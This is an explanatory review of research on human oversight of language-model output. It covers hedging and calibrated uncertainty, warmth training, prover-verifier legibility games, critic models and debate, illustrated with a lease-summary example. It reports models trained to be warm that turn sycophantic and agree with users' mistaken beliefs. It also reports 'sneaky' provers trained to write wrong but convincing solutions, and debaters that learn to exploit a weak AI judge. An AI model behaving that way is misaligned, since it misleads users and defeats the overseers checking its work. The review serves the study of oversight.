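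The main difficulty is choosing which errors to plant. If the altered summaries contain obvious contradictions, reviewers will practise finding errors that they and any automated filter already catch. The firm would do better to plant copies of real errors that both missed. It's uncertain how well a method developed for pictures would work with forty-page leases. Planting one error a month might also achieve very little if reviewers' alertness after a visible failure is as brief as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest.

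None of the experiments on forcing, disclaimers, citations or lessons tested people again days or weeks later. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and even the longer writing studies lasted about an hour. A remedy that works because it is unfamiliar will probably lose its effect first. Displaying the clause beside the summary should stay effective longer, because it saves the reviewer work every time.

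### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people reject wrong output specifically. The order is a judgement because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cause it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and other quick checks | Improved d′ with a language model, though most people never opened a link | Effort |
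| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Clear gain with a simulated AI, mixed results with language models | Habit, and possibly fluency |
| Planted errors with feedback | Good support in visual search, uncertain for text | Habit and belief in competence |
| Disclaimers | Helped on one of two tasks | Belief in competence |
| Highlighting and withheld answers | Largely made people reject more advice of both kinds | Belief in competence |
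| Short lessons | Better quiz answers, with no test of reviewing | Belief in competence |

Remedies that target only people's beliefs about a model have the weakest support. This fits the experiments in which changing those beliefs barely changed how often people followed the model. Effort and habit look like better targets. Paying people for accuracy while giving them feedback increased d′ more than any remedy in the table.

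We have the least evidence about fluency, because none of these experiments varied how well the model wrote. Having reviewers answer first is the most promising way to counter its influence, since a reviewer who has already written "six months" has formed her view before she reads the model's prose.

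## Which changes to the model restore scrutiny?

The best-supported change is to have the model express doubt, which makes people question its answers more. This helps people find errors reliably only if the model expresses doubt mostly when it is wrong, and current models do that only partly. Some evidence also supports training models to write solutions that are easier to check, and having two models argue opposite sides of a question. Nobody seems to have shown that giving a model a less human manner makes people check its answers more.

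### Doubt that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can judge a model's chance of being right from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

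With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures the second problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that didn't reach readers.

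In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave only that phrase and the answer. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, even though the AUC was no higher for long explanations (0.54) than for the phrase and answer alone (0.57).

The wording in that experiment did not depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that did, the researchers kept only the judgements where wording and confidence happened to match, such as those where a low-confidence answer began with "I am not sure". Among these, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were narrower than with ordinary explanations.

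This was a simulation, though, and no participant used a model that consistently expressed uncertainty when it was warranted. People who used such a model might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

Getting better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones didn't lead participants to better answers either. On the exam questions, participants gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted. An overseer often doesn't need to know the answer, because she can look it up. If the lease summary said "I am not sure that the notice period is three months", the property manager would only have to read clause 31.

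### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Half of the answers began with a first-person hedge in one of these groups, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and with an impersonal hedge in another, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

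| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that the word "I" makes a hedge work better. People without AI did at least as well as any other group. They used an internet search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

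The hedges improved accuracy, most likely by prompting people to look for other evidence, which showed them which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported using an internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. An exploratory analysis suggests that the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Simply trusting hedged answers less would not explain the gain. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other, and people would have rejected right and wrong ones alike.

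That group was also about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have worked largely as a general reminder that the system could be wrong. A reminder may wear off, and the typical session lasted only about 20 minutes.

Hedging some answers might also make the others seem safer to trust. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, slightly more than the 80.9% in the group without hedges. That difference may be due to chance, but one participant said they mostly assumed the AI was correct when it seemed confident.

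The exact phrase matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be smaller than it looks. Still, a developer can't assume that users will read a phrase as strongly as it was meant.

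### How accurate are models' doubts?

Random hedges helped in an experiment where half of the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, where most answers are right, hedges that don't track errors would mostly lead people to check correct answers, and people would soon learn to ignore the hedges.

A model's confidence, like a person's, can match its accuracy on average and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews studies that measured this separation and reports an AUC usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

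One simulation used a model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when it is unsure. With an AUC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. That share would be about 28% with an AUC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to silence because the user still gets the answer. But the reviewer then has to decide what to do with the hedges. Suppose a model writes 1,000 lease summaries, 50 of them flawed, and its confidence has an AUC of 0.79, the average in one of the studies Yona and colleagues cite. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.14. If the model hedges on 10% of the sound summaries, it will hedge on about 44% of the flawed ones.

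| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries | 22 | 28 |
| Sound summaries | 95 | 855 |

A hedged summary is about six times as likely to be flawed as an unhedged one, so it makes sense for the property manager to check the hedged summaries first. But if she checks only those, she will miss at least 28 flaws. The reviewer in the earlier example, who had no hedges to go by, caught 60% of flaws and missed 20.

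The AUC figures come from questions that models answered from memory, and models may be better or worse at detecting when they have misread a document. Many of the figures also come from models such as GPT-4, which are well behind current ones.

The doubts models express are less informative than their internal confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically sound confident even about answers they would contradict if asked again. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four models and the human participants tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results. But Yona and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, even though they made up more facts.

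Yona and colleagues want developers to aim for *faithful uncertainty*, which means that the confidence in a model's wording matches how consistently it would give the same answer. Developers can test for this without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question many times, but training a model to do it is harder. A fixed set of examples that pairs certain questions with "I don't know" goes out of date as the model learns more, and the model may pick up a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. There is also growing evidence that the later stages of training, which make models helpful and safe, damage the confidence signal the models had before.

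Even a perfectly faithful model would express no uncertainty about an error it makes every time. If it always misreads clause 31 as "three months", its summary will state this without hedging, and the manager will have no warning.

### Warmth and errors

A developer can also change a model's manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how warmth affects accuracy. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models.

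The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. When the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

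Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Three of the models were also trained on colder rewrites of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. Perhaps people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two habits together.

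A warm model therefore makes more errors for its overseers to catch, especially errors the user already believes. If the property manager writes that she has had a dreadful week and thinks the notice period is three months, a warm model is more likely to agree with her.

There is no good evidence yet that making a model less warm leads people to check its answers more. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors but didn't study users' checking. Yazan and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people visited other sources, though it made them more willing to agree when the chatbot was wrong. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges changed people's behaviour without changing how human the system seemed (3.00 out of 5 with hedges, 3.07 without). The case for toning down warmth rests on the model's accuracy and on people's willingness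 to agree with it.

### Training a model to be checkable

The wording of a hedge indicates how confident the model is, but the reader still has to find the error. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make that easier. They call a solution *legible* if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any mistake. A paragraph can be pleasant to read without being legible, since it may contain nothing that anyone can check.

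When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

The researchers' alternative pits a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores how convincing they are. Each round of training has two steps:

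1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives new problems with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should write solutions that are right and convincing, and a sneaky one should write solutions that are wrong and convincing.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on the margin m, which is how much more convincing a solution is than the average for that problem. Solutions less convincing than average get −1, and the rest get the rewards in the table.

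| Prover's role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +m | −m |
| Sneaky | −m | +m |

The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, and training on them makes it harder to fool in the next round. The helpful prover then has to convince this improved verifier. The hope was that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as before the training and much more often right. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall known as the *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce this shortfall by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the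 solution for readers.

The contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so training a model this way may also teach it to write errors that people miss. A firm that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert could use these, because it needs subtle ones.

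The method needs problems with known answers, and so far the researchers have tested it on only one set of fairly easy ones. Clear writing probably mattered more under the 45-second limit than it would to someone with time to work through a solution. A lease summary has no answer key, though a developer could create one for facts such as dates and notice periods. The prover might then learn to quote the clause, since a verifier could easily check a quotation.

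### Critics and debaters

A developer can also leave the first model as it is and give the reviewer a second one. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024 OpenAI tested critic models on computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

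In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. The method relies on false claims being easier to attack than to defend.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. In one of these studies, from 2023, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

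Carro and colleagues ran a new test without hidden texts, with 507 human judges across five experiments. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

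| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with a debate and with a weighted vote were statistically significant. The evidence that debate beat the single advocate is weaker. The debate group began with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that gain.

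Debate may make people better at judging questions they know little about, but even after a debate, individual judges were wrong 42% of the time when choosing between two statements.

AI judges benefited less consistently than human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who replaces the human judge with a weaker model to save money therefore can't count on the same gain.

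### Does a second model just need checking too?

Whether a second model restores scrutiny depends on whether the reviewer can test its claims. If a critic points out that clause 31 gives six months, the property manager can read the clause herself and doesn't need to trust the critic. The judges in the debate experiment had only two fluent arguments, so they had to decide which one to believe. They were still better placed than someone who hears one side, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

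When a critic finds nothing wrong, she has to trust it, and she may then check less, as with an automated filter. Two models with similar training may also miss the same flaws, and both might accept a convincing argument for three months. A critic from another developer, or one that is given the lease but not the first model's summary, would probably protect her better, though it could still make the same mistakes.

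Debate also needs two answers to compare. People will arrange a debate about the notice period only if someone already suspects that it is wrong, and the debaters won't argue about a penalty clause that the summary omits. A critic can look for omissions, so it may be better for checking long documents.

Training the helper can also create problems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters to win over a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another study from that year, however, models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Human judges have weaknesses too, and these will matter more as debaters become more persuasive.

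### Why developers may not choose the cautious model

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedges with the clearest benefit also reduced people's wish to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant complained that the answers were "very non-committal". The impersonal hedges did not reduce it, but their benefit could have been due to chance. A developer who chose among the three versions by asking users which they preferred would probably not pick the one that helped users most.

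Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences has already made models sound too convincing, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

Accuracy tests can push developers the same way. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing. Yona and colleagues find that most leading models rarely decline to answer questions on a test of obscure facts, and make many errors as a result. The legibility tax also deters developers from making a model easier to check, because it may then score lower than a competitor's.

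In response to the objection that users dislike hedging, Yona and colleagues point out that a model could flag a single date or line of code instead of hedging its whole answer. In a lease summary, for example, it could flag only the notice period. This would interrupt the reader less and show her where to look. They don't test this approach on users, and the closest evidence is discouraging. When Bo and colleagues highlighted the words a model was unsure of, people found its advice less helpful.

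Public criticism can work in the other direction. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI reversed a change to ChatGPT's personality because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Users could see that fault in ordinary conversation. They are less likely to notice that a model sounds too sure of a notice period, and the property manager's firm would have no reason to pay for a more cautious model until it counted the errors its reviewers miss.
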